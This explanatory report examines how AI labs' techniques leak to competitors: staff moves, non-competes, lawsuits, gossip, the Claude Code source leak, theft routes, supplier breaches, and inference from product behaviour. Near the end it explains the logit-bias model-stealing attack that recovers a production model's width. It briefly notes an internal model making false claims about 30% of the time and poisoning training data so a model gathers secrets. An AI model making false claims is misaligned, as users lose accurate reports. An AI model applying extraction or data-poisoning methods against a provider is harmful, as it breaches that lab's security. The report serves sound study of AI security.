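A company whose score rose by one standard deviation was worth about 2.3% more the next year, after allowing for the size of its AI workforce, its assets and other factors. Companies that rose sharply in the ranking later gained about 10% in value relative to similar companies that didn't. Recruits' knowledge could explain this, but so could good prospects, which attract both staff and investors. Li and colleagues did not measure whether any knowledge passed between companies. Their data also end before the recent contest for researchers and leave out OpenAI and Anthropic,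 which were private.

### The moves of 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025 Meta recruited heavily from OpenAI and other labs for a new superintelligence unit under Alexandr Wang. Researchers have since moved between labs in nearly every direction. The table lists some of the best-known cases.

| Researcher | From | To | When | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | Meta | June 2025 | Helped build GPT-4 |
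| Barret Zoph and Luke Metz | Thinking Machines | OpenAI | January 2026 | Co-founded Thinking Machines after leaving OpenAI |
| Noam Shazeer | Google | OpenAI | Mid-2026 | Co-invented the transformer |
| John Jumper | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Mid-2026 | Led AlphaFold and shared a Nobel Prize for it |
| Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines | OpenAI | Mid-2026 | Co-founded Thinking Machines after leaving OpenAI |

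Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded the start-up Thinking Machines in 2025. Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Meta later made Zhao the chief scientist of its new unit, but several of its other expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Meta also hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

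Nobody has a reliable count of how many AI researchers have changed employers. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), an automatically compiled list, has 50 moves between January 2025 and late August 2026. Keenable's *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* (2026), compiled the same way for almost the same period, has 68. The two lists also differ on whether more people went to Meta from OpenAI or from Google DeepMind. Both depend on press reports, which favour famous people, so they may miss an engineer who knows how to keep a large training run stable.

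Axios reports that some researchers move because they want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a stock-market listing, and some because they worry that AI will soon automate their work and end their bargaining power. It also reports that researchers want computing power and freedom to pursue their own approach. A lab that is short of chips therefore can't keep everyone by raising salaries.

These moves show how little a lab can protect by keeping its methods secret. OpenAI told the public almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, but everyone who worked on the model knew some of its methods, and some of those people now work for competitors. That does not mean they disclosed anything they shouldn't have. It is also unclear how much their knowledge of GPT-4 was still worth when Meta began hiring, since the model was more than two years old. News reports of the moves almost never identify which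 techniques the new employer gained, and outsiders have no way to check.

### Non-competes

When Hyundai tried to hire two of Samsung's key engineers, Samsung's chairman appealed to South Korea's president, who made both go back. Song and colleagues add that junior engineers who had worked on Samsung's most advanced chips still moved to Hyundai and LG and spread the technology there.

Employers elsewhere rely on non-competes, clauses that forbid employees to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. In California, where most American frontier labs are based, a 19th-century statute makes these clauses void, with narrow exceptions. Since 1971, the state's courts have not let companies avoid the statute by writing another state's law into the contract. A researcher can therefore resign from one San Francisco lab and start at another the next week.

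Many people attribute Silicon Valley's frequent job changes to this law. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, used monthly survey data to compare computer industries in large American cities. They found that college-educated men changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. But they acknowledged that the comparison could not separate the law's effect from that of other differences, such as local culture.

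Michigan's repeal of its ban on non-competes was closer to an experiment. The ban dated from 1905, and the legislature repealed it in 1985 as part of a general antitrust reform, apparently without realising it. One lawyer recalled that the change came "really out of the blue". Companies had not lobbied for it and inventors could not have planned for it, so the law probably caused any change in behaviour that followed.

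Marx and colleagues traced 98,468 inventors who, before the repeal, had patented in Michigan or another state that did not enforce non-competes. They counted an inventor as changing jobs when successive patents belonged to different companies. Outside the car industry, Michigan inventors became 19.8% less likely to move, relative to inventors in the other states. The effect was stronger for specialists, who have few potential employers other than competitors. Most frontier AI researchers are in the same position. These figures come from a draft, but the version published in 2009 also found that enforcement reduced mobility, and more so for specialists.

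A rough calculation shows how much delay non-competes would give a lab. Suppose its researchers leave at random after two years on average, and non-competes cut turnover by a fifth. The average stay would rise to 24/0.8, or 30 months. But a rival needs only one of the people who know a technique. If 20 people know it, the first will leave after about 24/20, or 1.2 months. With the lower turnover this becomes 1.5 months, a gain of nine days. Not every leaver joins a competitor, so the real waits would be longer. The lab would still gain far less from non-competes than the average stay suggests, and less than it would gain by telling fewer people about the technique.

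Non-competes also have drawbacks. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) reports that after the repeal, technical staff in Michigan switched to other industries more often, and those who switched earned less, presumably because they could no longer use all their skills. Other inventors, especially those whose work had the most influence, left for states that did not enforce the clauses. A Michigan lawyer told Marx and colleagues that companies liked having a "hiring shield" until they realised they had lost a "hiring sword", because they could no longer recruit from each other so easily. Judges also tired of the clauses and began to enforce them less strictly.

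### Notice periods and non-competes in Britain

English judges also rejected non-competes at first. In the earliest recorded case, from 1414, an employer tried to stop a former employee, a dyer, from practising in the same town for six months. The judge was so annoyed that he threatened the employer with jail. English courts today will enforce a non-compete if its length and scope are reasonable.

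Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, held some staff in Britain to non-competes of six months, and some senior researchers to a year, while continuing to pay them. Google replied that it used such clauses selectively. The British government had proposed in 2023 to cap non-competes at three months, but this had not become law when the article appeared.

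Notice periods can add to the delay. Senior employees in Britain often have to give three months' notice, and an employer can put them on garden leave, which means they spend it at home on full pay. They are still employees during it, so they can't start work for a competitor. Contracts often subtract this leave from the non-compete, so that the two together still last six or twelve months.

Knowledge of a technique can lose its value during a non-compete. DeepSeek published R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, so a researcher who left OpenAI on the day of that announcement with a six-month non-compete would have reached a rival after a working method was already public. A one-year non-compete would outlast the value of many smaller techniques. But a researcher with a good memory can still use the most general lessons a year later, and can spend that year reading what other labs publish.

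Non-competes also delay each departing researcher separately, so a competitor that hires one DeepMind researcher every few months waits up to a year for the first, and then the others arrive as often as they would without the clause. DeepMind has to pay each of them during the delay, and some good candidates will refuse to sign. It is unclear how well the clauses hold for researchers who move to California. Since 2024 the state has declared non-competes void wherever people signed them, although a British court does not have to agree.

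### Suing over trade secrets

A lab without an enforceable non-compete can still sue a departing researcher and the new employer. Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* reports that eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in quick succession in the summer of 2025. That August, xAI sued one of its former engineers, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. In September it also sued OpenAI, accusing the company of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal.

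Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and shows only that eight people left for the same company at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She let xAI revise its complaint.

xAI's second attempt failed on June 15. Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). She also held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). This time she dismissed the case with prejudice (Chen, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets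 has been thrown out*, 2026), so xAI can't bring the same claims again.

After almost nine months, xAI's lawsuit had not delayed OpenAI. Sarah Tishler, a litigator at Beck Reed Riden, explained the difficulty in comments that the firm reproduced in *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*. Under the federal trade-secrets statute, xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets. Most evidence of that would be inside OpenAI, and a company usually can't demand a rival's internal documents until its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss.

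The suit against Li probably achieved more. In September 2025 the court temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor. In February Bloomberg Law still described him as an engineer who had "intended to join" OpenAI, so by then xAI seems to have kept him out for about five months. The June ruling did not decide his case, which is separate. Such an order depends on evidence that somebody took particular files, so a court is unlikely to grant one against a researcher who takes only what she remembers.

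Apple has also sued OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work. Axios reports that Apple accuses OpenAI of using internal Apple codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. If Apple can prove this, it will have shown misconduct by OpenAI itself, which Lin found missing from xAI's complaint. A victory might limit what recruiters can ask in interviews, but it probably wouldn't make the former employees return to Apple.

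## Conversation, shared suppliers, leaks and theft

A researcher can pass on a technique without changing jobs. People from rival labs meet at conferences, have friends in common and take calls from each other's recruiters. A researcher who describes her current work in an interview at a rival lab reveals it to a competitor, even if she turns down the offer.

### Why engineers help competitors

Engineers at competing companies sometimes help each other on purpose. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, studied this among American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. He interviewed managers at the four largest companies, six others picked at random, and Quanex, which he added because people in the industry said it behaved differently. Managers at every company except Quanex said they routinely traded private know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some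 companies had trained a competitor's workers for free or sent their own staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

Typically, an engineer with a problem calls an acquaintance at another company. He helps if the answer isn't vital to his own employer and she seems knowledgeable enough to be useful to him one day, and she then owes him a favour. Nobody keeps a tally, but people who never give anything back stop getting help. Collins's laser builders behaved similarly, since nearly every laboratory preferred to share information with people who had something to offer in return.

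Von Hippel used a simple model to work out when trading know-how is profitable. In the model, two competing companies each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. R is what a piece earns a company when both have it, and ΔR is the extra it earns when only that company has it.

| | The other company shares | The other company keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **You share** | 2R | R |
| **You keep quiet** | 2R + ΔR | R + ΔR |

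If R is 3 and ΔR is 1, each company gets 6 when both share and 4 when both keep quiet. Sharing is better for both, although on any single occasion a company would do best to take the other's know-how and give nothing, which would earn it 7. Engineers share anyway because they expect to need help again. If ΔR is 5, each company still gets 6 when both share but gets 8 when both keep quiet, so they have no reason to trade. In general, trading benefits both companies when R is greater than ΔR.

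The model therefore predicts that companies will keep quiet about know-how that is worth much more while competitors lack it. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel's team that they exchanged most know-how freely, stopped when an important government contract was coming up, and resumed once it was awarded. A competitor could have worked out the same things independently, but not before the deadline. Companies also have reason to keep quiet for years about a discovery that others could not easily repeat. Quanex gave a different reason for not trading, saying it had nothing to learn from the others, though some of them disagreed.

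If AI researchers behave the same way, they will help a friend at another lab fix an unstable training run, a problem any good team could eventually solve itself. They will say nothing about a method as valuable as OpenAI's reinforcement learning on reasoning was before o1, and they will be more careful than usual just before a release. But the evidence for the model is thin. Von Hippel could not check what companies told him about their own trading, and his examples from other industries are anecdotes. In his early interviews, trading was common in aerospace and rare among makers of powdered-metal parts, so we can't infer from the steel industry how much to expect in AI. Minimill managers also knew about the trading and approved of it. At a frontier lab that forbids it, there would presumably be less trading, or at least less that managers know about.

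Once an engineer shares something, she can't control where it goes next. The person she told can trade it to engineers at a third company, who don't care who invented it as long as it is new to them. Engineers also misjudge which information is vital to their company. One minimill earned an extra $140 a ton for several years because only it could roll a certain shape of steel. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

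### Rumours between AI companies

An essay by Buck and Anders, written in Buck's voice, describes what he hears from people at the frontier labs as someone just outside them. The researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of. Others occasionally volunteer what seem to be important commercial secrets. He often gets good gossip about one company from friends at another, because some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors.

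Many people at AI companies know something they could let slip. Buck estimates that a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't, even though the companies divide up some information internally.

Still, some valuable secrets have lasted. Buck and Anders count ten months from when the work behind o1 is first known to have existed to o1's release. This secrecy fits von Hippel's prediction, since the method, reinforcement learning on reasoning traces, was very valuable to a lab that had it alone. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about it.

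People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text. Buck and Anders don't say whether people at the two companies heard about the laws or found them independently.

They also think frontier companies have rarely all known something important that was not public. If so, gossip either spreads few important techniques or spreads them so widely that they soon become public. This is one well-connected person's impression, and nobody has counted how many techniques pass this way. A rumour also usually reveals that something works but not the algorithm or settings.

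Buck and Anders think gossip might stop if one company pulled far ahead, for example because its own AI systems were speeding up its research. One reason, based on von Hippel's model, may be that a company with a large lead has little to gain from an exchange. Its employees might still talk to impress friends or improve their job prospects.

### The Claude Code leak

Sometimes a company discloses its own secrets by mistake. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, consists of a Claude model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, manages what it remembers and limits what it may do. Anthropic sent customers the harness in scrambled form and kept the readable source code private. On the night of March 30 to 31, 2026, it published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm, a public site for JavaScript packages. The package included a 59.8-megabyte debugging file that let anyone recover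 the original source code.

Chaofan Shou, an intern at the start-up Solayer Labs, had posted the discovery on X with a download link by 4:23 a.m. New York time, according to VentureBeat. About 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files were public. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic removed the package promptly, but people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times.

Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said the leak happened because the team got one of the few manual steps in its release process wrong (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reports that an early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source in February 2025. Days before the second leak, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model.

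Anthropic asked GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to take the copies down on copyright grounds. heise's *Claude Code Leak* counts 8,100 takedown requests in the first wave, which Anthropic quickly narrowed to just under a hundred. PiunikaWeb reports that some of the notices affected copies of a repository that Anthropic itself had made public.

The ideas in Claude Code remained available after the copies were removed. A Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to rewrite the core of the program in Python, as Claw Code. As with the port of Bun to Rust, the agent had the whole original to work from. Claw Code's creators say that it contains none of Anthropic's files. Copyright protects the text of a program more than the ideas behind it, so Anthropic would have had a harder case against a rewrite than against a copy. The rewritten versions were still online on April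 1. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claw Code gained about 100,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, within days.

A competitor reading the code could learn how Anthropic had solved some practical problems:

- **Memory.** A coding agent gets confused if it carries its whole history along. Claude Code always keeps a short index in view, with about 150 characters per line, and each line points to a file of notes that the agent opens only when necessary. It searches old transcripts for specific terms and does not reread them. Its instructions are to treat its own notes as hints and check them against the actual code.
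- **Speed.** The harness runs several tools at once only if a programmer has marked them as safe to run together. Searching and reading files are safe, while editing is not.
- **Plans.** The code contained an unreleased mode called KAIROS, in which the agent keeps working in the background and tidies its notes while the user is away.
- **Problems.** Comments in the code recorded that version 8 of an internal model, Capybara, made false claims 29 to 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for version 4.

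Even readers with the source code could misunderstand it. VentureBeat took Capybara to be a variant of Claude 4.6, but the draft announcement Fortune had seen described it as a new class of model, larger than Anthropic's biggest. The code also showed how Anthropic tried to prevent another kind of leak. When its staff use Claude Code to contribute to public software projects, a mode instructs the model to keep internal information out of its descriptions of the changes.

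The leak did not include Claude's weights, and a harness contains little about how a lab trained the model inside it. VentureBeat described the leak as a $2.5 billion boost to competitors, but that figure is Claude Code's annual revenue and doesn't measure how much the code helped anyone else.

Barbaste and colleagues provide better evidence. They compared the source code of eleven harnesses, using the leaked copy for Claude Code, and had both April and July 2026 versions of eight of them. In those three months, Codex adopted Claude Code's names for hooks, the points where users can attach their own commands, and added a way to import Claude Code sessions and settings. OpenHands, an open-source harness, became able to read Claude Code's plugin format. But users need to know the hook names and plugin format to use them, so competitors could have copied both without the leak. Competitors might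 also have borrowed the memory design or other internals in ways a feature comparison would miss.

Other evidence also suggests that the damage was limited. OpenAI, Google and Mistral were already developing their harnesses in the open, so competitors had plenty of good code to learn from. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, reportedly fixed at least 74% of the bugs in a standard test, compared with 72.7% for Claude Code. The developers measured these scores themselves with different models, so the scores don't show that the small harness is better, but they suggest that much of Claude Code's half-million lines serves other purposes, such as safety, recovery from errors and a pleasant interface.

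The leaked code also became outdated quickly. By July, Claude Code had reached version 2.1.206, which Barbaste and colleagues warn may differ from the March copy they had to use. A competitor that hired one of the tool's engineers could have asked them why Anthropic made each choice and what it planned to do next.

### Theft

Most theft is harder to study than an accident like this, because a lab whose technique somebody copies still has the technique and may never notice. RAND therefore relied on expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which somebody could obtain an algorithmic insight without permission, from software flaws and bribery to an armed break-in. They took most of these from RAND's earlier study of how to protect weights and added six that matter especially for ideas:

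| Route added for insights | Why it matters more for ideas than for weights |
|---|---|
| Former employees | They remember techniques but can't remember billions of weights |
| Drawing information out of someone in conversation | A few sentences may be enough |
| Surveillance from outside the premises | A whiteboard or a discussion can reveal an idea |
| Surveillance inside the premises | The same applies to meetings and screens |
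| Reading over someone's shoulder | A glimpse of code may be enough |
| Tampering with training data so that a model gathers secrets | The model may have access to private code and documents |

Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten at other times. They judged whether each route was feasible for each of five classes of attacker. The weakest is roughly one person with limited security experience, a few days, up to $1,000 and no existing access to the lab. The strongest is a state operation with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND puts a disgruntled senior researcher in the middle of the five classes, alongside major criminal hacking groups, because a lab would have to invest about the same amount to protect itself against either.

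The experts thought even the weakest attacker could use several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, tampered open-source software and tricking staff. These routes need little skill and depend mainly on the lab's mistakes. The experts worried most about people, especially employees who reveal too much in casual conversation or a conference talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a lab's own AI tools can cause leaks, since a coding assistant with access to all the lab's code may show an employee work she isn't allowed to see.

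For these ratings, each expert gave a yes-or-no answer, and RAND combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5. A high score therefore shows that the experts agreed a route is feasible, not that it usually works. If every expert believed that a stranger could get a useful technique out of one researcher in fifty, they might all answer yes, and the route would get the same score as one that nearly always succeeds. The scores also don't measure the odds that a complete operation would succeed, because real attackers usually combine several routes.

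The ratings give a lab good reason to think that others besides foreign intelligence services might be able to obtain its techniques. The lab can't tell from the ratings how many techniques have already leaked, or whether anyone who obtained them had the chips to use them.

### What suppliers see

Companies that work for a lab also hold some of its information, and many of them serve its competitors too. In the steel industry von Hippel studied, equipment suppliers visited plants to sell, repair and advise. They were good at noticing modifications and quickly told other plants about them.

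AI labs use several kinds of supplier, and each learns something different. A company that produces training data has to know which skills its customer wants to improve and what counts as a good answer. A cloud company can see how many chips a lab rents and for how long, so it can roughly estimate the size of a training run. Chip makers help customers speed up their software, so a chip maker's engineers may learn about a model's design before its release. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities, may see what an unreleased model can do, but they usually don't need to know how the lab trained it.

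Contracts can forbid suppliers to disclose any of this, but the suppliers' staff still remember what they learned. People who have worked out how to write good reinforcement learning problems for one lab will probably write better ones for the next, even if they share no documents.

Data suppliers may hold the most sensitive material. Even labs that publish their algorithms say little about their data, so a competitor could learn things from a supplier that it would not find in papers or weights.

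Such a supplier can be vulnerable to hackers. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that programmers use to connect their software to AI services. The code, which was found and removed within hours, collected login details. It affected thousands of companies, including Mercor, a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

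Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of conversations between Mercor's AI systems and contractors. Mercor confirmed the breach but did not answer Fortune's questions about the gang's claims. Reports that the stolen material included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed in early April.

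Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. None of this establishes that a competing lab received anything. But the attackers put all three customers at risk without breaking into any of them, so even a lab with perfect security of its own depends on the security of every supplier that knows what it is working on.

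## What a released product reveals about how it was made

Even if a lab publishes nothing and its staff and suppliers keep its secrets, its competitors can be among the first to use its product. They learn that what the product does is possible, and they can estimate the model's size from its speed, price and answers. Until recently, some could also calculate exact details of the model's design from the numbers an API returned.

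### From Q* to R1

In November 2023 news reports described Q*, an OpenAI project that could supposedly solve school-level mathematics problems. Those reports mark the start of the ten months of secrecy that Buck and Anders count before o1's release. Competitors followed o1 much faster:

| Date | Event | Days since o1 |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI opens a preview of o1 | 0 |
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek puts R1-Lite-Preview on its chat site, claims results on a par with o1-preview in mathematics, and lets users read the reasoning | 69 |
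| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 with its weights and a paper; Moonshot publishes a paper on its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5 | 130 |

DeepSeek's speed could have come from OpenAI's demonstration, the earlier rumours, training on o1's outputs, or research that DeepSeek had already begun.

A demonstration helps competitors even if it reveals no method, because it changes which projects are worth paying for. Suppose a lab can try large-scale reinforcement learning for $10 million and expects success to be worth $30 million. If it puts the chance of success at one in five, the attempt is worth $6 million on average, which is less than it costs. After a competitor has shown that the approach works, the chance might be four in five, and the same attempt is worth $24 million. The rising scores in OpenAI's charts also gave other labs a reason to continue if a small first run disappointed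 them. OpenAI billed customers for o1's hidden reasoning and reported how many tokens it took, so anyone could see roughly how long the model reasoned before it answered.

The rumours about Q* seem to have had much less effect. In the ten months between them and o1's release, no other lab released a comparable model. The reports didn't explain the method, and outsiders couldn't check the claims. Some labs may have started work because of the rumours, but there is no public evidence that any did.

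DeepSeek could also have trained its model on text from o1. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning traces, which were the most useful part, but a customer could still collect answers and summaries. When the journal Nature published DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025, the company denied learning from OpenAI's reasoning in this way, but acknowledged that the web pages it had used for pretraining included answers written by OpenAI's models. It also reported that its method greatly improved a mathematics model that Alibaba had released before o1 existed. This shows that reinforcement learning can produce such reasoning without text from o1, though it doesn't prove what R1 was trained on. Buck and Anders still suspect that distillation contributed a good deal to open-weight models in general.

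DeepSeek had also been working on the problem for some time and had published GRPO seven months before o1. Ten weeks is very little time to write training software, collect thousands of checkable problems and finish a run, so DeepSeek had probably begun before September. Moonshot used a different algorithm for Kimi k1.5, so it probably had its own research to build on.

Several labs may have been ready at the same time because their pretrained models had become good enough for this kind of training, which works only if the model sometimes gets an answer right. If every attempt at a problem fails, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A lab that tried the method with a weak model in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that the method did not work.

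Most likely, DeepSeek's earlier research let it move fast, and seeing o1 convinced the company to put much more computing power into that research. The dates alone can't prove this, but they suggest that OpenAI gained more time by keeping o1 off the market than by hiding how it worked. Not all of those ten months count as a lead, because some of them must have gone into building the model.

Buck and Anders think competition now forces companies to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. Earlier, by their account, OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after completing its pretraining. A company can also show competitors what a model can do without releasing it. Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model a month after it began using the model internally, when it had no plans to release it.

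### Speed and price

A competitor impressed by a new model will want to know how large it is. If it is much larger than the competitor's own model, the obvious response is to train a larger one. If the two are about the same size, the other lab probably has better data or a better technique.

A model's speed is a clue to how many weights it uses for each token, because the chips running it have to read those weights from memory every time it writes one. A server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips can read about 26.8 trillion bytes per second. If a model writes 60 tokens per second on such a server, the server can read at most about 450 billion bytes per token (26.8 trillion / 60). At one byte per weight, the model therefore uses at most about 450 billion weights for each token.

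Every step of this calculation depends on a guess. The limit doubles if the company stores weights in half a byte or spreads the model over 16 chips. A mixture of experts reads only some of its weights for each token, so the whole model could be many times larger. The model could also be much smaller if the company accepts a lower speed to serve more customers at once.

Analysts combine speed with price to estimate a model's size. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which generated about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million tokens. With very efficient software, a company might have been able to run the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. But Epoch AI assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost, which meant Sonnet had to be considerably smaller than GPT-4. Sonnet also stayed fast with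 100,000 tokens of text. From this evidence, Epoch AI guessed that Sonnet had around 400 billion weights.

The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* describes the same approach for GPT-4o, which generated 100 to 150 tokens per second at $10 per million tokens. Epoch estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion weights, while the original GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion. Alan D. Thompson, who keeps a public table of model sizes, quotes an Epoch analyst's warning that such an estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, which would put GPT-4o anywhere from 100 to 400 billion weights.

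Even with errors that large, competitors could see that the best models had become several times smaller since GPT-4. They could conclude that money was better spent on improving training than on making models larger, but they could not tell which training improvements had made the smaller models possible.

Price on its own is a weaker clue to a model's size, because companies set prices to win customers as well as to cover costs, and may cut a price without changing the model. Still, Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti found in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* that among models of known size, the larger ones tend to have higher input prices.

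### Counting what a model knows

Another way to estimate a model's size is to ask it obscure questions. A model can't work out the founding year of a minor museum by reasoning, so if it answers correctly, it must have stored the year in its weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) has 1,400 such questions at seven levels of difficulty. Some of the hardest ask for the field of a computer scientist whose work has only 10 to 50 citations.

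Li first tested 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. A model with ten times as many weights typically scored 15.9 percentage points higher. The best-fit line puts a model with 1.6 trillion weights at about 75%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, or 7.5 points more. That gap corresponds to about three times as many weights (10^(7.5/15.9) ≈ 3), so the estimate for GPT-5.5 is roughly 4.7 trillion weights.

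The 90% range runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. That range is reliable only if GPT-5.5 saw about as many obscure facts in training as open models of its size would have, answers when it knows something rather than declining out of caution, and fits a line that continues beyond the largest open model Li tested. An earlier version of the paper scored the answers differently and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion, twice the current estimate.

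Li tested the method on open models, whose sizes are known, by leaving each one out and predicting its size from the others. 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two, but some were far off. The method gave 18 billion weights for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, and 490 billion for an NVIDIA model that has 70 billion. Its estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus also fall from 1.3 trillion weights in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8. Li doesn't believe the model shrank, because the later versions declined to answer far more often.

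*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) calculates only a minimum size for a model, based on how much well-known text it has memorized. The minimum was below the true size for all 16 open models tested, and the team then applied the method to 21 closed models. A minimum is less likely to be wrong than a single estimate, but it is also less useful to a competitor deciding how much to spend.

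Two models that share a base tend to invent the same false answer to a question about an obscure fact, while separately trained models usually invent different ones. Li compared successive OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 and found that each shared few errors with the next. This suggests that OpenAI retrained the model each time rather than only adding post-training, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it. If OpenAI did retrain it, a competitor could learn from a few hundred questions how OpenAI was dividing its training budget.

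### Long prompts

Outsiders can learn something about a model's attention mechanism by timing it on long prompts. With ordinary attention, doubling the prompt's length quadruples the comparisons between tokens but only doubles most of the model's other work. If attention is a large part of the computation, a chart of waiting time against prompt length will therefore curve upward.

Epoch AI measured how long several models took to produce their first token. The times for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra curved clearly upward as prompts grew, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 behaved very differently. The companies' prices were consistent with these results, as OpenAI charged double for input once a prompt passed 272,000 tokens and Anthropic charged the same rate at any length.

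A competitor might suspect from the measurements that Anthropic uses a form of attention that needs less computation, perhaps similar to DeepSeek's sparse attention. Anthropic could also be using different chips, dividing long prompts among more of them, or making short prompts wait. The measurements are a reason to investigate more efficient attention, but a competitor can't determine from them which of the many published kinds to try.

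### What the logits give away

Timing and price only allow estimates. For a while, customers could calculate one fact about a closed model exactly, which was its width. This is the number of entries, d, in the vector h that the model has computed by the time it chooses its next token. The model multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and d columns. The result is a list of logits, the raw scores that the model then turns into probabilities:

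logits = W × h

The vocabulary is much larger than d, so the logits can't vary freely. The table shows a tiny model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two. Each logit is calculated by multiplying each of the two numbers in the token's row by the matching number in h and adding the results.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
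| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| ran | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| the | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 5 |

A customer who sees only the last three columns will notice that the third is twice the second minus the first. Any further prompt will also give some combination of the first two columns, because every h is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The customer can conclude that the width is two without seeing W or h. In general, the width equals the rank, which is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others, provided the customer has tried more than d prompts.

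In a real model, rounding errors make every column slightly different from an exact combination. The customer therefore calculates the table's singular values, the same measure of strength that Muon evens out, and looks for a sudden drop. In an open model with a width of 2,048, about 2,048 singular values are large and the rest are close to zero.

Two teams published this method in March 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) had to work around a limit in OpenAI's API, which returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. They used logit bias, a setting that let customers add a number to a token's score, or logit, for example to block a word. With it they pushed four tokens of their choice into the top five, alongside the token that was already most likely. If they added 20 to a chosen token's logit and it came out 5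 above that token's, it must originally have been 15 below.

The tests needed only slightly more tokens than the model's width, not the whole vocabulary. At four tokens per query, a width of 2,048 takes 512 queries for each of 2,048 prompts, or about a million queries in all. OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed the widths.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting all of W |
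|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

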